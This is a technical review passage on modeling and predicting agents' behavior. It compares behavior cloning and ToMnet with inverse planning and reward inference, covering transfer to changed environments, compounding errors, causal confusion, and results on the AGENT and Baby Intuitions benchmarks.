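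If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, the probabilities that minimize the loss are the tallied frequencies. For the rat at the start of its maze, these are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for the three alleys, which give a loss of 0.38. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that nothing in a table carries over from one state to a similar one, and that researchers mostly use neural networks to get around this. All states share a network's weights, so fitting the actions in one state also changes the predictions for others. This lets a cloned policy make an informed prediction for the rat at the barrier, but two networks that fit the open maze equally well may predict different alleys there.

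To predict a whole path, the observer has to feed each predicted move back into the model, and an early mistake can lead to states that the agent never visited, where the model is less reliable. In the standard analysis, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length of the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the growth is only linear if the training uses log loss, the demonstrator's policy is deterministic and the model uses the same parameters at every step. Their main results assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the demonstrator's policy exactly. They also assume that the trained model acts in the same environment as the demonstrator, so they give no guarantee for a new maze.

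Cloning also predicts individuals poorly when the records come from many agents with different goals. If half the rats want food and half want water, a single policy fitted to all of them will predict that each rat is equally likely to seek either.

### The three parts of ToMnet

Rabinowitz and colleagues' machine theory-of-mind network (ToMnet) deals with this by giving the policy a summary of the particular agent as an extra input. It consists of three neural networks trained together.

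The character network reads the agent's past episodes. It turns each episode into a short vector, a list of two or eight numbers in the original experiments, and adds the vectors up:

e_char = f(episode 1) + … + f(episode n)

Because this is a sum, the number of episodes can vary and their order doesn't matter. An agent with no recorded episodes gets a vector of zeros.

The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode, along with the character vector:

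e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char)

ToMnet's mental state network is meant to capture what changes during an episode, such as which parts of the maze the agent has already seen. Rabinowitz and colleagues left it out of their simpler experiments, where the agents had nothing to remember.

The prediction network takes the current state and both vectors, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. In most of the experiments it also predicts which objects the agent will have consumed by the end of the episode and which squares it will occupy on the way. The training loss adds up the losses for all these predictions with equal weight. The part for the next action is

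−ln π̂(a | s, e_char, e_mental)

which is the loss from behavior cloning with two more inputs. No part of the loss refers to what the agent wants.

Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the training as meta-learning, or learning to learn. Ordinary behavior cloning learns about an agent by adjusting the network's weights. ToMnet's weights stay fixed after training, and it learns about a new agent by computing a character vector from a few of that agent's episodes. In each training example, the network predicts what an agent does next from some of its past episodes, and the agent varies from example to example. Training therefore favors weights that extract useful information about any agent from a few episodes over weights that suit only one agent. The researchers compare the trained weights to a prior over agents and the character vector to a posterior for one agent. Their method is a form of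 amortized inference, which means training a network in advance to output the result of an inference that an observer would otherwise compute separately for each case.

### What was new in the tests

All the experiments used 11-by-11 grids containing four objects, and an episode ended when the agent reached any one of them. With a few exceptions, the test mazes were new layouts from the same random generator as the training mazes.

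ToMnet could not have succeeded on the test mazes just by memorizing the training mazes. Even without walls, there are about 24 billion ways to place four different objects and an agent on 121 squares, and the longer training runs used 32 million examples. But the test mazes had the same size, kinds of object and range of wall counts as the training mazes (up to four walls in the simpler experiments and up to six in the others). Success on them shows that ToMnet can interpolate among similar mazes, but it isn't evidence that the network could handle a much larger maze or one full of narrow corridors.

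**Random agents.** The agents in the first experiment ignored their surroundings. Each had fixed probabilities for its five actions (four directions and staying put), drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. As in the earlier example of the red and blue objects, the best possible prediction comes from adding α to the count of each action. When α is 0.01, agents nearly always repeat themselves, so after one step to the left, the predicted probability of another should rise from 0.20 to 0.96. When α is 3, it should rise only to 0.25. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents for each value of α, and its predictions for new agents came close to these optimal ones. The mazes were also new, but this made no difference because the agents' actions did not depend on the maze.

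Each network made worse predictions about agents with a different α from those in its training, because it had learned the wrong prior for them. A network trained on a mixture of highly predictable and highly random agents learned to distinguish the two.

**Goal-seeking agents.** In the second experiment, each agent strongly preferred one of the four objects, received a small penalty for every step, and computed an optimal route. Given one full episode of a new agent's behavior, ToMnet made predictions that broadly matched what the agent did in a new maze. In another version, it was given only one move from each of up to ten earlier mazes, and its predictions improved with the number of moves. Even with no earlier moves, it did better than chance, because all these agents leave corners and take an object if it is the only one within reach.

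In a third version, a fifth of the agents had a much higher penalty per step, so they usually took whatever was closest. If an agent had made a long detour to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the same object from anywhere in the next maze. If it had taken the closest object, ToMnet predicted that it would probably take a nearby one again. According to the naive utility calculus, people reason in the same way, but ToMnet had no built-in representation of rewards or penalties. The researchers did not run an inverse planner on the same mazes. It would have been a demanding comparison because these agents were optimal planners.

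**Deep reinforcement learning agents.** The agents in the third experiment were neural networks trained by trial and error to visit a subgoal and then their favorite object. Some were blind, some saw a window of five by five squares but had no memory, and the rest had both the window and a memory. ToMnet trained on 120 agents and was tested on 120 others. The test agents came from only 30 separately trained networks, because the researchers made four agents from each network by switching the objects in its input.

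The table gives the log loss for predicting the test agents' next action. The last column converts this loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actions the agents took. Assigning equal probability to all five actions would give a log loss of 1.61 and a probability of 0.20.

| Parts of ToMnet | Log loss | Typical probability of the true action |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction network only | 1.12 | 0.33 |
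| With mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| With character network | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.48 |

The full network's loss was 0.72 for the training agents, so it did almost equally well with agents it had never encountered. When the researchers gave it another agent's character vector, its loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than guessing, so it was clearly using what it had learned about the individual agent.

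The last set of experiments, on false beliefs, adapts the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology. In that test, a child watches someone put an object away and leave the room. Somebody else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. In the grid version, an agent sees its favorite object and then walks away to reach the subgoal. When it gets there, the objects sometimes swap places, either within its view or outside it, and the agent may then turn back. ToMnet's input covers the whole maze, including swaps the agent can't see.

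The real agents became much less likely to turn back if they could see the swap, and behaved as before if they could not. ToMnet predicted this pattern for new agents in both hand-built and random mazes, although it overestimated the effect of distant swaps. Its predictions were similar even when the researchers removed all swaps from its training data. No other experiment went as far beyond the training distribution. However, a network could produce this result without a concept of belief. In ordinary mazes, objects that an agent has not seen do not affect its next move, so a network that had learned to ignore distant parts of the maze would also ignore distant swaps.

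### Doing without a planner

Rabinowitz and colleagues had several reasons for not building a planner into ToMnet. They wanted the observer to learn for itself how agents behave, and they argued that writing a model of that behavior by hand becomes intractable as agents and tasks grow more complex. Agents may also be biased or far from optimal, and a planner that assumes near-rational choices would then mislead the observer. The observer also has to keep up with an agent while watching it, and inverse planning requires a lot of computation.

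A network without a planner can still represent something like a goal. The goal-seeking agents differed almost only in their favorite object. A summary that identifies this object (one of four, or two bits of information) is enough to predict an agent in any maze, whereas a list of its moves in every possible maze would not fit into a vector of two numbers. Training therefore favors the goal-like summary. When Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted the two-number vectors of 100 agents, the vectors were grouped by favorite object, even in a network trained only to predict the next action. The eight-number vectors for the deep reinforcement learning agents had no visible structure until the researchers added a penalty on the amount of information in the vectors. Some of the numbers then indicated the type of agent and others its favorite object.

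The prediction network must still predict a move from the favorite object and the layout. ToMnet does this with a mapping learned from millions of mazes rather than by computing a route, so it may fail in an unfamiliar kind of maze even if the character vector correctly identifies the goal. Variety in the training data is therefore crucial. In *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) trained a ToMnet on one fixed layout, and the policy it learned succeeded in only 11% of trials when they moved the gap in a wall. A related network that could rearrange the walls during training, which led the agent to take other routes, succeeded in 71%.

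Researchers continue to develop networks of this kind. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* describes a 2022 version for agents whose traits change over time, and *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists one called TOMMY, which has an added memory. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar network in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked to predict what a partner is about to do, such as pick up an onion. Its training data label these intentions, so the network does not have to learn them from actions alone.

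## Theory: when a goal carries over and a learned behavior does not

Whether an inferred goal or a learned policy predicts better in a new place depends on what has changed there. To see why, treat the agent's policy as the output of a planner:

π = Plan(R, T, b)

R is the agent's reward, T is the transition function and b is the agent's belief about its surroundings. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, use a more general formula of this kind to describe most methods of learning from behavior. They also distinguish the real T, which determines where the agent's actions lead, from the agent's idea of T, which it uses to choose those actions.

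If a barrier changes T to T′ and the agent's belief becomes b′, the agent will follow Plan(R, T′, b′). An observer who has inferred R and knows T′ and b′ can compute this new policy. Knowing π alone is not enough, because agents with different rewards and beliefs can follow the same policy in the old maze and different policies in the new one.

### Conditions for transfer

Inferring the reward therefore helps when the reward stays fixed, another input changes, and the observer knows about that change. If any of these conditions fails, the advantage can disappear.

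Suppose the rat has just eaten and is now thirsty, so its reward has changed. An observer who still predicts the rat's path by planning routes to the food will be wrong in every maze. A direct model fitted to both hungry and thirsty rats might do better if its input includes the time since the rat last ate.

If nothing changes, the observer needs only the old policy to predict the agent. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) compared its reward-learning method with one that learns only a policy. The two methods imitated a demonstrator about equally well in the original environment, but learning the reward worked much better when the environment changed. The way the agent plans can also change. A frightened rat might stop comparing routes and run down the alley it knows best, which a tally of its past choices would predict.

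Finally, if the observer doesn't know about the barrier, she predicts the shortest alley, as the tally does. If she knows about it but the rat does not, she has to plan with the rat's outdated belief, because planning with her own map would give the wrong prediction.

All of this depends on the observer assuming roughly the right planner for the agent. A rat that takes the shortest alley to the food may want the food and plan well, or it may want to avoid the food and plan terribly. Jarrett and colleagues note that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner or its inputs cannot infer anything useful from behavior alone. They fix some parts of the formula by assumption and infer the rest.

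### Is the reward the shortest description?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell considered a reward function, rather than a policy, the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" way to define a task (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network maps positions to moves and can play well without searching ahead. Describing that mapping takes a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. But to predict moves from the short description, an observer also needs the rules of Go and the computation that turns the goal into moves.

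Ng and Russell themselves drew attention to a difficulty, which is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. A less trivial case is reward shaping, which adds a term to the true reward r:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent gains Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so the additions largely cancel along a path and the best policy stays the same.

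A shaped reward can nevertheless fail in a new maze. Suppose that the food is worth 20 to the rat, each step subtracts 1, and the three alleys are 4, 6 and 10 steps long. If choosing an alley is a single action and there is no discounting, the true rewards are 16, 14 and 10. With Φ equal to 16 at the start and 0 at the food, the shaped rewards are 0, −2 and −6. Both sets of rewards explain why the rat prefers the shortest alley. But an observer who has learned only that the alleys are worth 0, −2 and −6, without connecting these values to the food, will predict that the rat keeps entering the shortest alley after the barrier closes it. An observer who has learned the values of the food and each step will predict that the rat takes the longest alley, for a total of 10.

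The shaped numbers give how much worse each action is than the best one in the old maze. Fu and colleagues show that a simple version of their algorithm learns this kind of reward, and that planning with it after a change often reproduces the old policy. To avoid this, they make the learned reward depend only on the state. If the true reward also depends only on the state, and the original environment meets a technical condition, then a state-only reward that explains the agent's policy there gives the right policy under any transition function. They also prove the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to have this guarantee for every possible change. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines which environments allow a learner to recover such a reward.

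Without a restriction of this kind, the data may be of almost no use for predicting behavior in the new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, two rewards can fit many kinds of data from the original environment equally well and yet differ by any amount wherever the transitions have changed. In the open maze, for example, the rat was never blocked when it tried to walk forward, so its behavior there places no limit on how much it might enjoy pushing against a barrier. The observer's prior, rather than the rat's behavior, rules out this implausible possibility. Bayesian inverse planning does this in large part by considering only a short list of goals.

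### Rewards tied to one environment

The right reward for describing a task can depend on the environment. *Generalized Inverse Planning* (Xie, Gao and Zhu, 2020) discusses an agent that should maximize its chance of reaching a goal without first entering a bad state. The goal has a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.8. If the agent slips with probability 0.1, any reward below −0.16 for the bad state produces the desired behavior. If it slips with probability 0.3, the reward has to be below −0.48. An observer who settles on −0.2 in the first environment will explain the agent's behavior there perfectly but predict it wrongly in the second. A value of −1 would work in both, but if the agent always acts optimally, its behavior in the first environment gives the observer no reason to prefer −1 to −0.2.

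Goals about the order of events cause a related problem. People usually fold both sleeves of a shirt before folding it in half, whichever shirt it is. A reward that depends only on the present state cannot express this order in a way that holds across environments. The observer can add a record of past folds to the state, but has to know that the order matters. Xie and colleagues fit a utility to the order in which states occur in the demonstrations, whereas maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would fit average features.

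Some policies are also simpler than any goal that would explain them. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a figure that moves straight ahead and turns whenever it meets a wall. It has no destination, and a single rule predicts its whole path. The rule carries over to other mazes because it refers only to what is directly in front of the figure. So a direct description can transfer well if it uses the same features that the agent responds to. Ng and Russell's claim therefore holds for agents that plan rather than for behavior in general.

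### Why cloned policies drift

A cloned policy can also go wrong in an environment where nothing has changed. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed how its mistakes accumulate. Let e be the probability that the policy makes a mistake in a state the demonstrator would visit, and let T now stand for the number of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the policy into unfamiliar states and it never recovers. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in all, so the expected total is at most

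e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = eT(T + 1)/2

This grows with the square of T. If e is 0.01 and the policy never recovers, it averages 2.0 mistakes over 20 steps and 7.2 over 40. If its mistakes had no effect on later states, these averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound as T²e and note that some problems do produce quadratic growth. In their remedy, DAgger, the current policy acts, the demonstrator says what it would have done in the states that follow, and the trainer adds these answers to the training data and trains again. This reduces the growth to roughly linear if the demonstrator could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Someone training a robot can often question the demonstrator this way, but someone predicting a stranger's driving usually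 can't question the stranger.

Drift is not a problem for an observer who sees the agent's real position before every prediction, because each prediction then starts from a state the agent actually reached.

How bad drift gets depends on the demonstrator and the kind of action. Foster and colleagues' linear bound for log loss covers deterministic demonstrators, but they also show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable if the demonstrator acts partly at random, as Boltzmann-rational agents do. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, error can grow exponentially with T. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for smooth, deterministic imitators, even if the demonstrator is also smooth and deterministic and small disturbances to the system die out by themselves. Predicting several actions at once can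 avoid this, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Exponential growth is a worst case, however. When Foster and colleagues cloned a simulated walking robot, which has continuous actions, the clone's performance relative to the demonstrator did not get worse over longer runs.

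Inferring a reward does not by itself prevent drift. Simchowitz and colleagues' result also covers inverse reinforcement learning when the learner has no further contact with the environment. Their proof depends on the learner not knowing the transition function, and they point out that a learner who knows it can avoid the exponential error. So protection against drift comes from knowing how the environment works, which lets a planner work out a way back. An observer needs the same knowledge to carry a goal into a new maze.

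### Spurious cues

A cloned policy may also rely on the wrong feature of a situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since braking usually lasts for several frames, the light predicts braking in the next frame very well, and the network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light never comes on, so the network doesn't brake for pedestrians. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road and drives well. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the cause as a hidden common factor, the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake and so turns on the light.

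de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input in several standard tasks. In the video game Pong, the network with this extra information predicted held-out demonstrations better and played worse. They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent path had a better validation score than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it covered only 54% of the distance and had 6.5 collisions on average, compared with 3.4. The number of collisions varied a lot between runs, so the distance is the more convincing of the two differences. The usual check on held-out data from the same source would have selected the worse driver.

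The brake light remains a good cue for an observer who predicts a real driver one frame at a time, as long as the bulb works. It becomes a problem when the observer has to predict a whole maneuver from its beginning, or when the light is broken. De Haan and colleagues train a policy that can use any subset of the features, then find the right subset by querying the demonstrator or by trying the policies out.

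Inferring a goal has the same difficulty. If the food in every maze has been next to a lamp, the rat's routes cannot show whether it wants the food or the lamp. An inverse planner whose possible goals include both would at least remain uncertain, but one that includes only the lamp would be as wrong as the network that relies on the dashboard.

### The case for direct models

In all these failures, the model makes predictions in situations that differ from its training data. If a network trains on enough different agents and environments, there may be no such difference, and theory then favors the direct model.

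The argument, which Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) set out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, starts from a population of agents and environments. Draw one of each at random, record an episode, and let ξ be the resulting probability distribution over episodes. For any predictor q,

(expected log loss of q) − (expected log loss of ξ) = KL(ξ ‖ q) ≥ 0

The KL divergence on the right measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. So no predictor can have a lower expected loss than ξ itself. Given the episode so far, ξ predicts the next action by

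ξ(next | past) = Σ P(next | past, type) P(type | past)

where the sum runs over all the types of agent and environment in the population. This has the same form as the prediction formula for inverse planning. If every agent in the population plans toward a goal, the sum is inverse planning, with the correct planner and the correct prior. If some of them follow habits, it includes those habits in the right proportion. A network that reaches the minimum loss makes these predictions without computing the sum, so giving it a planner would not improve them.

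In practice, the network has to be flexible enough to represent ξ, and its training has to succeed. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on simple prediction and gambling tasks, networks trained this way behave much like the ideal Bayesian solution and even carry out similar computations. A correct planner can still help when data are limited. This fits Swamy and colleagues' finding that a model with the right assumptions about a simulated driver needed less data than a black-box network.

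Ortega and colleagues' analysis also shows that ξ has an extra log loss of at most ln(1/P(type)) over the whole episode, compared with a predictor that knows the agent's type from the start. For a type that makes up 1% of the population, the limit is 4.6, or an average of less than 0.05 per action over 100 actions. For a type absent from the population, P(type) is zero, so there is no limit. The same applies to environments absent from the population, such as mazes much larger than any in the training data.

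In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues use coin flips to demonstrate the dependence on the population. They trained networks on coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. After five heads in a row, the best prediction for this population is a probability of 6/7, or 0.86, for another head. If the only coins have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the best prediction is 0.80. They tried to adapt the networks to the two-coin case by optimizing an extra input at the start of each sequence. This never made the predictions optimal, but changing the networks' weights could.

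### Agents and devices

An observer who doesn't know whether an agent plans can compare the two hypotheses using the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the observed behavior under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If the hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor equals the odds between them after the observations.

In the rat example, suppose the goal hypothesis, "it wants the food", and the tally of alleys assigned the same probabilities to all 50 runs in the open maze, so the Bayes factor is still 1. The barrier then closes the two shorter alleys. With some allowance for error, the goal hypothesis gives the longest alley a probability of 0.80 on every run. Excluding runs down the shortest alley, the tally has four runs for the middle alley and one for the longest, and each new run adds to the count. The rat takes the longest alley three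 times.

| Run after the barrier | Probability from the goal | Probability from the tally | Bayes factor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 4.0 |
| Second | 0.80 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 9.6 |
| Third | 0.80 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 17.9 |

Three runs at the barrier are more informative than 50 in the open maze, because the hypotheses make different predictions only at the barrier. If the rat keeps taking the longest alley, the tally gives that alley a higher probability than the goal hypothesis does from the 17th run on, and the Bayes factor starts to fall. A direct model that had already learned to give the longest alley a probability of 0.80 at a barrier would have kept the Bayes factor at 1 throughout.

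Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a general test. Their "devices" map inputs directly to outputs, and their "agents" choose actions that serve a goal. Each side is a weighted mixture of many hypotheses, and the two sides start with equal probability. In their experiments, a figure moves around a grid with four balloons. A device's next move can depend only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead, and the test estimates the probabilities by counting. An agent heads for one of the balloons and takes a best step with probability 1 − ε, and the test averages over all values of ε. The table gives the total log loss for several paths. In each row, the lower loss marks the better explanation.

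| Path of the figure | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 gives a Bayes factor of about 940 in favor of an agent. The inefficient path also counts as goal-directed, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there. In another case, the figure headed for one balloon, then turned toward another. The device hypothesis had a loss of 64.5, while the agent hypothesis had a loss of 92.1 if the goal had to stay fixed and 30.3 if it could change. The conclusion can therefore depend on which goals the observer allows, as it did in Baker and colleagues' experiments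 with people.

The result depends just as much on which devices the observer allows. The devices here have no information about their location or anything beyond the next cell, so outperforming them is a modest achievement. Each path is also short and comes from a single layout, so the experiments don't test whether the better explanation would predict the figure's path in another grid.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a device side that contains every computer program, with more weight on shorter ones. Some of these programs are planners, so the description of an agent as a device can't be longer than a program that turns goals into actions, however long one watches the agent. They suggest penalizing slow programs as well as long ones, which would give less weight to devices that contain a planner. But planning on the agent side wouldn't be penalized, so almost everything could look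 like an agent, and they propose giving goals a lower prior to compensate.

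## Benchmarks that change the scene between observation and test

Orseau and colleagues used the layout where a path occurred to judge each explanation of that path. In two benchmarks from 2021, *AGENT* and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, the scene changes after the predictor has watched the agent, and the predictor then rates how surprising the agent's next moves are. Both benchmarks have results for an inverse planner and for neural networks.

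### AGENT and its two predictors

Shu and colleagues made 8,400 short 3D animations and combined them into 3,360 trials, of which 1,920 are for training, 480 for validation and 960 for testing. Each trial starts with one or more familiarization videos of an agent's typical behavior and ends with a test video of the same agent.

The trials cover four scenarios. In the goal-preference trials, the agent goes to one of two objects, and then the objects may change sides or have new obstacles in front of them. In the action-efficiency trials, the agent has to jump over an obstacle, which then disappears, shrinks, moves aside or gets a door. In the trials on unobserved constraints, a falling screen reveals whether anything made the agent's detour necessary. In the cost-reward trials, the agent crosses a medium obstacle to reach one object but gives up on the other unless the obstacle is easy. The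 test then shows both objects together for the first time. Each scenario has two to five types of trial, for a total of 13. The training trials contain no surprising test videos.

The inverse planner, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), contains a physics engine, a program that simulates how solid bodies move. It rebuilds the scene roughly, with cubes for obstacles and spheres for everything else. It then tries out settings for the physics, such as gravity and friction, and for the agent, namely a reward for each object and weights that turn the force needed for a movement into a cost. For each setting, a planner looks for the path with the highest reward minus cost. BIPaCK rates the setting by how close this path is to the one the agent took:

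P(path | setting) ∝ exp(−0.2 × distance between the two paths)

BIPaCK uses the training videos to narrow down the settings for agents in general, and the familiarization videos to narrow them down further for the specific agent. It then rates a test video by averaging the distance between the planned and actual paths over the settings that remain plausible.

The other predictor, ToMnet-G, is a version of Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet that encodes each scene with a graph neural network, in which every item is a node. Like the original, it relies on a character vector and must learn from the training trials how walls and rewards affect behavior. In the main results, both predictors received the exact position, size and color of every item.

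The table gives the share of video pairs that each predictor ranked correctly, where chance is 0.50. For comparison, Shu and colleagues had 300 people rate a sample of the test videos. The average of ten people's ratings ranked every pair correctly, while a single person's ratings ranked 91% correctly.

| Training | Predictor | Goal preferences | Action efficiency | Unobserved constraints | Cost-reward trade-offs | All |
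|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One person | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| All types of trial | ToMnet-G | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| All types of trial | BIPaCK | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| One type held out | ToMnet-G | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| One type held out | BIPaCK | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| One scenario held out | ToMnet-G | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
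| One scenario held out | BIPaCK | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The network was nearly as accurate as the planner when it had trained on every type of trial, but much less accurate when some types were left out. In the trials with unobserved constraints, both predictors receive the revealed scene, predict a path through it, and compare that path with the one the agent took, so the scores don't measure how well they infer what is behind the screen.

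### Shortcuts and a misjudged wall

Even with full training, when it scored 0.90 overall, ToMnet-G did much worse on some types of trial than on others. In two of the four types of goal-preference trial, the object that the agent likes less is behind the harder obstacle, and ToMnet-G scored 1.00 on both. In the other two, the objects were equally hard to reach, and it scored only 0.57 and 0.67, compared with 0.97 and 1.00 for BIPaCK. Shu and colleagues explain that the agents always turned away from an object behind a harder obstacle, so the network could predict the agent's choice from the obstacle without using its earlier preference.

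The same shortcut would explain its results on the cost-reward trials when it had not been trained on that scenario. It scored 0.95 where the less preferred object was behind the harder obstacle and 0.55 where the obstacles were equal.

In one type of efficiency trial, the agent in the surprising video passes straight through a wall. After training on only the other types of efficiency trial, ToMnet-G scored 0.05 on this one, far below chance, so it nearly always rated passing through the wall as less surprising than taking a possible path. The efficient path is roughly straight in most of those other types, and the network had probably learned to predict straight paths. A network trained on the other three scenarios, with no efficiency trials, scored 0.85 on the same videos.

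This contrast may help explain why holding out a single type hurt performance more overall than holding out a whole scenario. For the single-type test, Shu and colleagues trained a separate network on each scenario, so each network saw a narrower range of scenes.

BIPaCK was least accurate on trials with small walls, scoring 0.85 with full training and 0.75 without the efficiency scenario. It sometimes predicted that the agent would walk around a low wall that the agent actually jumped over, because its estimates of movement costs from the training trials were inaccurate. The familiarization videos improved these estimates, and without them its performance would have dropped by another 10–15%.

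The costs were one of the few things BIPaCK learned from data, so holding out trials left its planner and physics engine intact and removed only some of the data used to set a few parameters. Holding out the same trials removed much of what ToMnet-G could learn about obstacles.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses simpler scenes and separates training from testing more strictly. Simple shapes move around a ten-by-ten grid seen from above. A predictor receives eight familiarization trials and then a test trial, and must assign more surprise to the unexpected outcome than to the expected one.

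In the preference task, the agent goes to the same one of two objects eight times, in roughly the same place, before the objects swap positions. Other tasks introduce a new agent or wall off the preferred object. The efficiency task removes or moves a barrier, and the unexpected outcome is either the agent's old detour or a detour that takes as long as the direct path. In another version, some agents have moved inefficiently all along, so a detour should be surprising only from an agent that used to be efficient. In the last task, the agent has to put a key in a lock to remove a green barrier around an object. At test the barrier may be gone, present but not in the way, or still blocking the object.

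The 28,000 training episodes present the elements of these tasks separately. For example, the agent chooses between two objects only when both are very close to it, and it crosses the grid only when there is a single object. To pass the preference test, a network has to combine what it learned from both kinds of episode.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modeled on ToMnet. Two were trained to imitate the agent's actions and one to predict the next frame of video. All three learned the training tasks but scored 26–48% on the preference test, where chance is 50%. Two of the three usually predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. The third, which scored 26%, had learned the location the agent usually went to, which held the wrong object after the objects were swapped.

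The networks were nearly perfect at predicting efficient paths. The two that processed the familiarization trials in sequence also predicted efficient paths for agents that had wandered, so they scored 50% and 57% on that version of the task. Replacing the shapes with unfamiliar ones only slightly lowered the video network's scores, but showing the scenes in 3D lowered its score on the old-detour trials from 99% to 66%.

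Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then applied their hierarchical Bayesian model, which did not use the training episodes. The model reads positions from data files that accompany the videos, has built-in rules for moving and using keys, and uses search to find the most efficient route.

The model measures surprise in three ways: how much its estimate of the agent's goal changes during the test, how much its estimate of the agent's efficiency changes, and how improbable the agent's moves were under the model. With the prior described earlier, an agent that has gone to the blue object eight times has a 0.9 probability of doing so again. That probability drops to about 0 if the agent clearly goes to the red object, a change of 0.9, and rises to about 1 if it goes to the blue one, a change of only 0.1. A small classifier converts the three measures into a plausibility rating.

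This model scored 99.7% on the preference task and 99.2% on the task with a new agent, where the networks scored about 50%. It scored lower than the best network on three control tasks: 94.9% against 99.2% on the old detour, 97.2% against 99.9% on the detour of equal duration, and 98.8% against 99.7% when the green barrier was gone. In these control tasks, the correct prediction is that the agent takes the shortest path to the only object, and the networks had trained on 10,000 episodes of agents walking to a single object.

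### Later networks

*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) used a transformer, a network that learns which parts of its input to relate to one another. It took video as input and trained only on the benchmark's own episodes, but scored 81% on preferences. *Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) introduced the Intuitive Reasoning Network (IRENE), which takes exact scene descriptions as input, in the form of a graph of items and their spatial relations. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. Its first column of results gives the range for Gandhi and colleagues' three networks.

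| Task | Original networks | Video transformer | IRENE | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3–48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| New agent | 48.2–50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Preferred object walled off | 74.0–81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Old detour | 92.8–99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Detour of equal duration | 99.1–99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Efficient or wandering agent | 50.1–73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
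| Green barrier gone | 98.8–99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Green barrier harmless | 55.2–78.2 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Green barrier in the way | 47.1–62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

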